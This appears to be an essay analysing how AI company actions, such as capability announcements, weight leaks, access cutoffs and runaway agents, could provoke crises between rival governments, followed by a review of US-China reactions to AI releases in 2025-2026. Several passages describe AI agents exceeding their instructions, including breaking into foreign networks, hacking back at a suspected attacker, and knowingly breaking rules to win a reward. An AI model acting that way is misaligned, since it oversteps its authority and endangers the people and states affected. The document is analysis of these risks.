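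A launch can also leave a rival government short of time. If the new model is good at finding software flaws, the government has to repair its networks before criminals or foreign intelligence services use the model to attack them.

### A claim without a release

When a company announces a capability without releasing a product, outsiders have nothing to test. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rival governments learn little from words alone. In its bargaining model, a government that can say anything without penalty will say whatever gets it the best terms, so its rival learns nothing from the statement. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to bluff.

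A company usually addresses its claims to investors, customers and potential recruits, not to a foreign government. It may face lawsuits or lose sales if a claim is false, which makes its claims somewhat more informative than statements that carry no penalty. But it may exaggerate for reasons unrelated to strategy. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and live images. The company later confirmed that it had used still images and written prompts. A foreign analyst who took the video for a threat or a bluff would have misunderstood its purpose.

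Exaggeration can have serious effects even when it does not cause a crisis. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing large numbers of long-range missiles. Many Americans believed in a "missile gap", and the United States expanded its own missile program. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of the missiles. No similar instrument exists for checking a company's claim about an unreleased AI model.

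Companies also tend to attach dates to their claims. If a company says that its AI will do the work of its researchers within a year, and a rival government believes it, that government has at most a year to respond. It may also suspect that the company briefed its home government months earlier.

### Leaked and stolen weights

A leaked memo about an unreleased model can alarm a rival government much as a capability announcement can, but foreign officials may find the memo more believable because it wasn't written for them.

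A leak of the weights gives much better evidence of what a model can do, because whoever holds them can test the model at length and train away its refusals. A government whose spies steal the weights can therefore learn the model's abilities and use them itself, so the theft may leave it less anxious than before.

A leak of a model's weights is more likely to alarm the country that lost them. Its government suddenly loses a lead, and it may blame the rival state even if a criminal or an angry employee was responsible. It also has very little time to act before the copies spread. In early 2023 Meta began giving researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

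A leak may also alarm a rival that did not receive a copy. If the weights of an advanced American model turned up on military computers in Taiwan, Beijing would probably doubt that they had got there by accident, because an outsider may be unable to tell a careless loss from a secret transfer to an ally.

### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

The victim of a runaway AI agent usually notices the intrusion before learning its cause. Security staff find copied files, misused passwords and network addresses that lead to a data center abroad. They cannot see the agent's instructions, so they have to infer its purpose from its behavior.

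An AI agent changes its methods when one fails, so its attack can look planned even if no person planned it. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, and they cite investigations of the 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Skill also makes an attack look like the work of a state, because for years only a few intelligence services could carry out the most complex intrusions. Analysts who trained then may still take skill as a sign of a government.

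The victim may feel short of time because the intrusion is still going on or could be preparation for something worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks might lead a government to enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. An attack on an online store would be unlikely to raise that fear, but if the agent had entered a power grid or a military supply network during a dispute over Taiwan, officials might wonder how many other intrusions they had missed.

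### Cutting off a rival country

A company can also cause alarm by withdrawing access to its technology. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI moved to block developers in China and other countries it did not serve from connecting their software to its models.

A government in this position knows what its firms and agencies have lost, but it also loses a cheap source of information about the company's progress. Its engineers can no longer easily test each new version. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities, also becomes harder. The government has to guess more just when it expects to fall further behind.

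A company may cut off a country's access to its AI to prevent fraud or copying, but the cutoff will look like government policy. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so Beijing would naturally see a US company's cutoff as part of the same campaign.

Denying a rival something it needs can also give it a deadline to act, as the American oil cutoff did for Japan in 1941. Some historians argue that President Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but that the officials who handled the licenses turned a freeze of Japanese assets into a total embargo. If so, Roosevelt did not choose the most provocative part of the policy.

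Cutting off access to an AI model differs from cutting off oil, because China has capable models of its own and a fleet can still sail without a foreign one. In ordinary times a cutoff would most likely lead to a trade dispute. It would be more dangerous if a country's banks, hospitals or armed forces depended on the foreign model and the company withdrew it during a confrontation.

### The commitment problem

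War kills people and destroys wealth, so two rational governments should be able to find an agreement that both prefer to fighting. Part of Fearon's explanation for why they sometimes don't is that each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Japanese chief of staff estimated that Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to fight. Japan could not correct them, because they would not have believed a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. An AI company that wanted to prove its model harmless would have a similar difficulty, since a convincing proof might require handing over the model.

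Fearon also showed that war can break out between governments that agree completely about who is stronger. This happens through a commitment problem, in which one state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, giving its weakening rival a reason to act early. The rival fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side can dictate terms, even if it does not expect an attack.

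*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a version that numbers can illustrate. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy 20 of that, and the winner would take the rest. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning now and will have a 70 percent chance next year.

If the weakening state fights now, it has a 60 percent chance of winning 80 a year, which is worth 48. If it waits, the rising state will have a 70 percent chance of winning the same 80, which is worth 56, and will accept no less. That leaves the weakening state with 44 at best. It does better by fighting now, as long as it cares enough about the long run to give up what it might gain in the year before the balance shifts.

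Both states would prefer an equal split to war now. Each would get 50 a year, whereas the weakening state expects 48 from war and the rising state expects 32. But the rising state will be able to demand 56 next year, and no court or police force can hold it to its promise to take only 50.

In this model, a patient state prefers war when Δ × (1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If the rival's chance rose only to 60 percent, the left side would be 0.16 and the weakening state would wait. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts greatly from one round to the next, so a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same gain spread over many years.

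Fearon applies this reasoning to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

The same formula gives nuclear powers a reason for calm. If a war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in the chance of winning can make it worthwhile, because Δ cannot be greater than 1. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argued that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, since nobody could test one properly and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. The formula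 is less reassuring about measures less destructive than war, such as sabotage, because a government might choose one and then fail to keep the conflict limited.

### A promise on behalf of a company

In Fearon's and Powell's accounts of preventive war, the state that is growing stronger also makes the promise not to use that strength against its rival. With AI, a company may hold the new capability while its government makes the promise. Even a sincere government may be unable to say what the company will build next year or who it will sell it to.

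Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles that would exist even if the government controlled everything. First, rivals may give little weight to a promise made today, given what the country could gain by breaking it later. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and power may change the people who hold it.

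Both obstacles are at least as serious for a company. A penalty that would deter it now may not do so if its AI makes it vastly richer, and control of a company can change faster than control of a state. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within five days with a largely new board. A foreign government that had relied on an assurance from the old board would have had to seek another from the new one.

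A company's success may alarm a rival government even when the company is independent of its own state, because the rival may doubt that independence or expect it to end in an emergency. Independence should otherwise make the success less threatening, since a product that the state cannot command adds less to the state's power. The rival's doubts are hard for the company's home government to calm. Its promises about the company are less credible if it stresses how little control it has, but showing firm control gives the rival more reason to treat the company's model as a state weapon.

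### A simplified calculation

A simple formula can show how a rival's beliefs combine. This is a simplification, and no government decides this way. Suppose the rival acts when

r × (1 − h) × L > C

Here r is how strongly the rival believes, from 0 to 1, that the capability is real and decisive, and h is how strongly it believes that the company will be held to harmless use. L is what the rival stands to lose by waiting, and C is what it stands to lose by acting, measured on the same scale.

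Let L be 100, C be 30, r be 0.5 and h be 0.2. The left side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 40, so the rival acts. If the other government sends a message that convinces the rival the company exaggerated, and r falls to 0.3, the left side is 24 and the rival waits. The rival would wait at any r of 0.375 or below. Reassurance about use would also work, but with r still at 0.5, h would have to double to 0.4 to bring the left side down to 30.

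Private ownership can lower h if harmless use requires both that the other government means well and that it can control the company. Suppose the rival is 90 percent sure of the government's good intentions but only 30 percent sure of its control. Then h is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, the left side is 36.5, and the rival still acts. If the government had complete control of the system, h would be 0.9 and the left side would be only 5.

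The value of r depends on what the rival's leaders believe. Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon's essay, stresses that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do, whether or not they are right. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, whether the United States is close to having one, and whether it would use one to destroy other states. Given these doubts, modest reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack.

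These acts affect the calculation in different ways. A capability announcement mainly affects r. A cutoff raises L because the rival expects to fall further behind. Theft of the weights may lower L for the thief, who now shares the capability. Fearon noted that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let others gain some too.

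There are good reasons to expect the left side to be small and C to be large. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they think either might take the risk if it saw the other about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war in 1962.

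The formula leaves out a good deal, including the chance that action fails. It treats the beliefs as independent, but evidence that a model is powerful can also make a promise of harmless use harder to believe. It also treats a government as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that leaders may prefer a war that is bad for their country as a whole if winning it would improve their chance of staying in power. Leaders whom a foreign company has embarrassed at home might accept a high C for the same reason.

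### Catalysts with and without a plan

Long before AI, strategists worried that a third party could draw two powers into a war with each other. They called this a catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst that speeds up a reaction without being used up. According to *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018), Americans in the 1950s feared that a small nuclear power, by which they meant China, might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and emerge as the least damaged of the three. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) formalized the idea, using tables of each country's suspicions, likely retaliation and expected casualties.

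The fear faded during the 1960s. Hayes explains that both superpowers could retaliate overwhelmingly against a small state that tried this, so the plan made little sense. The fear returned after the Cold War, when more states acquired nuclear weapons and governments began to worry about terrorists, whom they could not threaten in the same way.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in 2021 that digital technology makes the old scenario more plausible. The Modern War Institute's summary of his argument, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, opens with a false news story from 2016. The story reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defense minister replied on Twitter that his country had them too. Israel's defense ministry then exposed the story as fiction. Johnson also imagines a hidden group that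 attacks two hostile states at once and makes each believe the other is responsible. He argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst, so they may not investigate carefully before they respond.

A company that alarms a rival government by accident doesn't want a war, doesn't deliberately choose a moment of tension and normally puts its name on its products. Its act is a form of inadvertent escalation, like the patrol of the *Maddox* in 1964, except that a government ordered the patrol. If one of the company's AI agents does something the company didn't intend, its records could help both governments establish what happened, although it may hesitate to share them for fear of lawsuits or a fall in its share price.

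The remedies also differ. The threat of punishment may stop a plotter, but at most it makes an unwitting company more careful. Exposing a plot ruins it, because the two powers then know that neither attacked the other. But after a company's alarming launch, both governments may learn the whole truth and still have a problem, because the new capability exists.

A company may also go from being a foreign government's target to being an attacker. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story about robotics companies that have become rich, self-sufficient and contemptuous of their own governments. Spy drones from an authoritarian country approach one company's plant, apparently to steal trade secrets. The company destroys them and then, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the foreign country. Its own government is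 furious and sends in the police. Fearing for their lives and freedom, the executives secretly launch a cyberattack on that government, partly to distract it and partly to make it more willing to attack the foreign adversary. The government traces the attack and uses military force against the company. The story ends with wars between companies and governments, and a biological weapon that kills most of humanity.

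Critch and Tsimerman offer this scenario as an illustration, and much of it depends on private fleets of robots that can mine, manufacture and fight by 2029. The opening is the most plausible part. The company has a real grievance and considers its response self-defense. The foreign government cannot easily explain its side without admitting that it was spying. Because it sent the drones itself, it may assume that another state ordered the response. By the time the executives start their secret cyberattack, they have become plotters in Kobe's sense, hoping to make their own government and another power fight each other.

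After intruders broke into Google's systems in 2009, the company's engineers gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source, according to American press reports. They seem only to have looked around, and their access led to no confrontation between states. An AI agent defending a company's network could enter a suspected attacker's computer much faster, and could do damage before anyone at the company had thought about whose computer it was.

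### Does commercial openness calm rivals?

There is a good argument that private companies make dangerous surprises less likely. A company has to publicize its products to sell them. It publishes research to attract staff, releases new versions every few months and lets foreign customers try them. A secret state program does none of this. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. If the leading AI projects were secret government laboratories, each side would know less about the other and might assume the worst.

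DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in early 2025 is a partial example. It moved markets, but according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, outside evaluations had marked the company as a sophisticated innovator well before that. People who followed Chinese AI closely had less reason to be shocked than investors did. China probably has an even better view of American companies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American research group IAPS, predicts that American security will not be good enough to prevent China from following technical progress inside the projects. It adds that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, which would keep r low in Beijing.

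Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before very advanced AI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could give them a common understanding of the risks. Brundage, in the same collection, replies that speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. Competition may also make the companies less transparent, and Kreps's argument depends on transparency.

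A company's products may only show a rival roughly where the company stood some months ago. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months the public could not use the company's best system. The technical report left out the model's size and how OpenAI trained it, and the company gave competition as one reason. A delay between training and release was tolerable when progress was slow, but a company could widen its lead by using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. In Powell's model, this kind of rapid shift is dangerous.

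Marketing makes a company's claims less reliable as evidence by overstating what its models can do. A rival government that hears frequent claims of a breakthrough may learn to ignore them, including a true one. It may also take an exaggerated claim seriously because it knows that unreleased models exist and cannot examine them.

Leaders who are unsure what they are facing may well decide to wait. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

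Commercial openness probably reduces the shock of an ordinary launch, but it does less to prevent alarm over models that a company keeps inside its own data centers. If a rival government's intelligence service discovers an internal model much stronger than anything on sale, that government may conclude that someone has been hiding a weapon, even if the company is only testing the model before release.

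## How have governments reacted to AI releases from the rival country?

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the American and Chinese governments reacted to four AI announcements from each other's companies. Two were Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The other two, a model called Mythos and a set of results in cryptography, came from Anthropic. Officials responded with bans, accusations, threats of sanctions and, in one case, an offer to talk. None led to a crisis between states, although Mythos came closest.

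### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights. It had also reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million in computing, far less than most people thought such a model required. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment," and on January 27 the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

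Trump said the same day that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call" for American industry, and added that cheaper methods could be a good thing. On January 28 his press secretary said the National Security Council was studying the implications. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy abilities from OpenAI's models. The U.S. Navy told its personnel not to use the company's products, and members of Congress introduced a bill to keep them off government devices. Taiwan and Australia barred their own agencies from using DeepSeek, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app. China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing never required companies to collect data illegally, and objected to what it called the politicization of trade and technology.

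Most of these measures applied only to the networks of the governments that took them. The main exception came in April 2025, when the US government required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Supporters cited DeepSeek to justify the rule, but officials had been considering it before DeepSeek's R1 model appeared. The administration agreed to allow sales again that summer.

The alarm over R1 faded fairly quickly, probably in part because American engineers could download the model and see what it could do. Beijing had no such way to examine Mythos. CAISI, the U.S. government's testing center for AI, has continued to test DeepSeek's models. It put the later DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a commentary by a participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks.

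### Mythos and who could use it

Anthropic announced a preview of its Mythos model in April 2026. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would be dangerous. To do harm with a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to break in, and often has to chain several flaws together to get from an outer system to a valuable one. Mythos could do much of this itself. One assessment cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* found that the model's exploit code worked on the first attempt more than 83 percent of the time.

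Anthropic gave access to Mythos only to its own researchers, some partner companies and security specialists it had vetted. Most of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, as Geopolitechs points out, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The partners could use the model to fix their own products first.

China was not included. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported on May 13 that the exclusion had raised concerns that attackers could use the technology to break into Chinese software and financial systems. Repairs to software used worldwide would also protect Chinese users, but Chinese-made software would not get the same check.

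A Chinese analyst would have found mixed evidence on whether Anthropic's Mythos was an instrument of the American state. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and the administration was trying to blacklist the company as a risk to government supply chains. Yet the White House was also discussing how federal agencies could use the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported that by May the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was testing Mythos. The article also reported that the United States and China were both testing advanced models for cyberattacks, possibly against each other.

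Countries with no quarrel with Washington were worried as well. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure and asked boards and senior managers to reassess their defenses. Some of the alarm in Beijing was therefore probably about the technology itself rather than where the company was based.

Mythos also affected Chinese companies. DeepSeek had never taken outside money, but within about two months of the Mythos preview it raised $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Three people familiar with founder Liang Wenfeng's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa of The Information that Mythos had changed his mind. An American company's announcement thus helped a Chinese competitor raise money, without either government having decided on it.

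### The request in Singapore

In April, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, hosted a closed "Track 2" dialogue in Singapore. In these dialogues, experts and former officials from rival countries talk unofficially, often about subjects their governments are not ready to discuss. At the Singapore meeting, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic's staff and pressed them to give China access to the company's AI model Mythos, but they refused, according to a New York Times report summarized in TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

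The exchange alarmed officials at the National Security Council. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. They may well have been right, since Chinese participants in such meetings usually keep in close touch with their government. But this was an inference by unnamed officials, and it follows the old pattern of looking for a state behind a private person's act.

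Even if Beijing did approve the request, it could have had several purposes. Access would have let Chinese engineers find weaknesses in their own banks and power grids before somebody else did, but also look for weaknesses in American ones and collect outputs for distillation. Anthropic could not easily allow the defensive use without the other two, because attackers and defenders search for the same flaws.

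It was unusual for a private company to receive such a request. During the Cold War, a government that wanted to inspect a rival's weapon had to ask the rival government. In this case, the Chinese representative asked the company's employees, and their answer affected relations between the two countries. The White House seems to have learned of the conversation only afterward.

In June the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to fears that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had gained access.

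### Did Mythos bring the two governments back to talks?

The American and Chinese governments held only one official dialogue on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted to talk about lifting export controls. The Trump administration showed little interest in another round. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said he had unsuccessfully urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue.

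Washington moved toward talks with Beijing on AI within weeks of the Mythos announcement. On April 24 a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the two sides had quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. Officials told the paper that the reason was "shared alarm in Beijing and Washington" over Mythos. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under Biden, gave the same explanation for Washington's change of mind in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

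For Washington, the evidence for this explanation is reasonably good. The timing fits, and serving officials gave the same reason. The reversal was also sharp, since senior members of the administration had openly mocked the idea of AI safety. Sullivan and Gewirtz had some reason to welcome this explanation because they had wanted such talks for years, but they were not its only source.

Beijing's motives are harder to determine. When a reporter asked on May 7 about plans for AI talks, the foreign ministry said it had no information. Singer, who organizes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, thinks it mattered that Chinese laboratories had gradually begun to test their own models for extreme risks. Officials also look for something to announce when a summit is approaching. Mythos probably determined when the talks resumed, but some of the reasons for holding them were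 older.

The summit produced less than the reports had suggested. China announced that the two sides would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and Washington at first made no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Soon afterward, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that talks would address how to keep such models away from "nonstate actors." Republican Senator James Lankford supported this, while Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and feared that talks would lead to intellectual property theft.

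Bessent's choice of subject may explain why Mythos could lead to diplomacy. American and Chinese banks both have reason to fear criminals with a powerful hacking tool, whichever country built it, whereas a new missile would not give the two countries a common enemy. The two governments were much less able to agree about attacks on each other. Trump told reporters that when he raised cybersecurity, Xi brought up American attacks on China. Trump added, "what they do, we do too."

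### Beijing's fear of a weapon

By the summer, Chinese officials were more worried about the American government than about criminals. Bloomberg reported on August 4 that officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar American models as potential offensive weapons. They also asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. The sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, could have been trying to influence the talks planned before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24, since appearing worried can help in a negotiation.

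Beijing had good reason to take Anthropic's Mythos model seriously. In June an American official had disclosed that Mythos found weaknesses in classified U.S. government systems within hours (CNA, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). A government has little to gain from admitting such weaknesses, so the disclosure probably made Anthropic's claims much more credible in Beijing.

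Chinese officials were also preparing penalties in case Washington acted first. The options included sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities. Neither would have hurt Anthropic much, because it does no business in China. But Beijing wanted a fairly friendly mood before Xi's trip, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*.

The criticism became public later that month, when Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a post entitled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease." It accused the American government of having "repeatedly retreated" from guarding the limits of AI. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, the post also described American proposals to control AI as an attempt to make China accept rules partly written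 by American companies. The first complaint is that Washington supervises its companies too little, while the second is that it works with them to hold China back. A government that believes both will take little comfort from an American assurance about a company's behavior.

On September 13 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. He listed six risks from AI, beginning with threats to political security. Under the second, on cyberattack and defense, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He wrote that the new capabilities posed serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

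Ministers of Chen Yixin's rank rarely name a foreign company's products as a danger to the country. Still, his article could have been harsher. Martin (2026) emphasizes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen also announced no countermeasure. He was writing for Chinese officials in a regulator's journal, where warning of a foreign threat also helps him argue for a larger role for his ministry. He also criticized closed models and presented China as the country that shares its technology. Intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had issued a similar warning in June, saying that such models could change cyber operations within months.

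Eleven days after the article appeared, Xi was in the United States. There he and Trump agreed to hold further talks on AI and to set up the AI incident channel, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

### Kimi K3 and the charge of copying

While Beijing worried about an American model it could not use, Washington was complaining that Chinese companies were copying American models. In April, three weeks before Trump went to Beijing, the White House had sent out a memo accusing Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation. The White House argued that this kind of copying was also a safety problem because the copiers could strip out the original model's protections, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*.

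In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which observers said could rival the best American models. Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's commerce ministry warned that it would respond with "all necessary measures". The ministry regularly uses such ominous language, but it deals with trade, and its options are to restrict exports and blacklist firms. In June, China had placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon put Alibaba and the carmaker BYD on a list of firms with military links.

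On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation. A day later, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected what she called unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Official Chinese coverage, such as China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), featured her reply prominently.

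The release of Kimi K3 gave Washington a new reason to press an existing complaint, and the threat of sanctions followed. Sacks had made the same accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025, and the April memo came out before Kimi K3 was released. Bessent and the three agencies objected mainly to how Chinese companies had built their models, and much less to what the Chinese government could do with them.

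A strong model from a rival country can also make a government less willing to restrain its own companies, and this may prove more important than the sanctions. Around the end of July, Trump said he was considering tighter controls on AI but feared restricting American firms so much that "we come in second to China."

### The lattice cryptography results

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography is a family of codes whose security depends on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is the leading candidate to replace codes that a large quantum computer could break, so news of a weakness in it could alarm any government that is adopting it to protect secrets.

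Before publication, on November 16, Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. Those members released their opinion on the day of publication. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it also showed the papers to any government in advance.

The main result is a method for attacking certain "structured" lattices with a quantum computer. Engineers build these lattices from repeating blocks to make the codes faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this does not threaten the codes that people are now adopting. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the attack takes about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the American standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding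 blocks, which greatly increases the number of steps the attack needs. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. CIRG's panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised organizations to continue moving to the new codes.

Specialists reacted calmly to the results. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reported the company's view that the results posed no real risk to today's security.

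Two days later, on December 2, the NSA made a more serious announcement. It warned that findings by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to some widely used encryption, although it and other agencies saw no immediate and widespread danger. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that each had found weaknesses in existing codes while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had promptly reported them to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

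Chinese media covered the warning within a day or two, in a factual tone. *Beijing Daily* (2026) led with the American call to upgrade encryption, and the Shanghai news site The Paper (2026) put the reassurance that there was no immediate threat in its headline. CGTN, the English-language state channel, was more dramatic. Its article *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026) described an "extraordinary late-night call" by American technology companies. It is unclear whether the Chinese government responded officially in those first days.

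The rival government would have had grounds to complain about the second announcement. For an unknown period, two companies and the American government knew of weaknesses in codes that much of the world relies on, and other governments did not. Because the NSA's job includes breaking foreign codes, a foreign intelligence service would naturally ask what the agency did with that knowledge in the meantime. Outsiders can't answer that question because the companies haven't disclosed the dates. Telling one's own government first is normal and responsible, but it makes a private discovery look like a state secret to a rival.

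China also has some ability in this field. On the same day as Anthropic's lattice papers, researchers at universities in Finland and China reported that Chinese AI models had helped them find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to withstand future computers. They rated 25 of these critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). A government whose own researchers can make such discoveries has less reason to see them as a weapon that only its rival has.

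### Was any of these a crisis?

The table compares the public record with the three conditions of a crisis.

| Case | Threat to basic values? | Limited time to respond? | Military hostilities likely? | What the rival government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Some American officials feared losing the technological lead | No | No sign | Reviewed the implications and restricted official use |
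| Mythos | Yes, to critical infrastructure, according to a Chinese minister | To some extent, since repairs had to come before attacks | No sign | Prepared penalties, warned in public and joined talks |
| Kimi K3 | Mostly a threat to American companies | No | No sign | Threatened sanctions and accused Chinese firms of copying |
| Lattice results | Little, given the cost of the attack | No | No sign | No known official response in the first days |

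Neither government is known to have put forces on alert, moved ships or aircraft, or warned of war over an AI release. The strongest threats concerned trade. The fall in share prices after R1's release might come closer to a crisis under the Quincy Institute's broader definition, which includes major economic damage, but prices recovered within months and neither government treated the fall as an attack.

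Mythos meets the first condition and part of the second, but an incident was missing. If hackers had used the model to shut down a Chinese power grid in August, officials who already considered it a weapon would have had a ready culprit.

The public record may not reveal every crisis, because the definition of a crisis depends on what leaders believe in private. In November 1983 some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be cover for a nuclear attack, and most people in the West learned of this only years later. A similar alarm over Mythos could remain secret in Beijing. But Beijing was preparing a state visit instead of preparing for fighting, and a government that expected fighting would probably have left some trace of its preparations.

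### Do releases not cause crises, or was it a calm period?

One reading of this record is that AI releases do not cause crises. A launch destroys nothing, and a rival that falls behind can hope to catch up. Geopolitechs collects estimates that the best Chinese models were roughly six to twelve months behind the best American ones in the spring of 2026. In Powell's model of preventive war, the danger comes from a large and lasting shift in power. A lead of less than a year is a poor reason to risk a war, as long as the weaker side believes the lead will stay that short.

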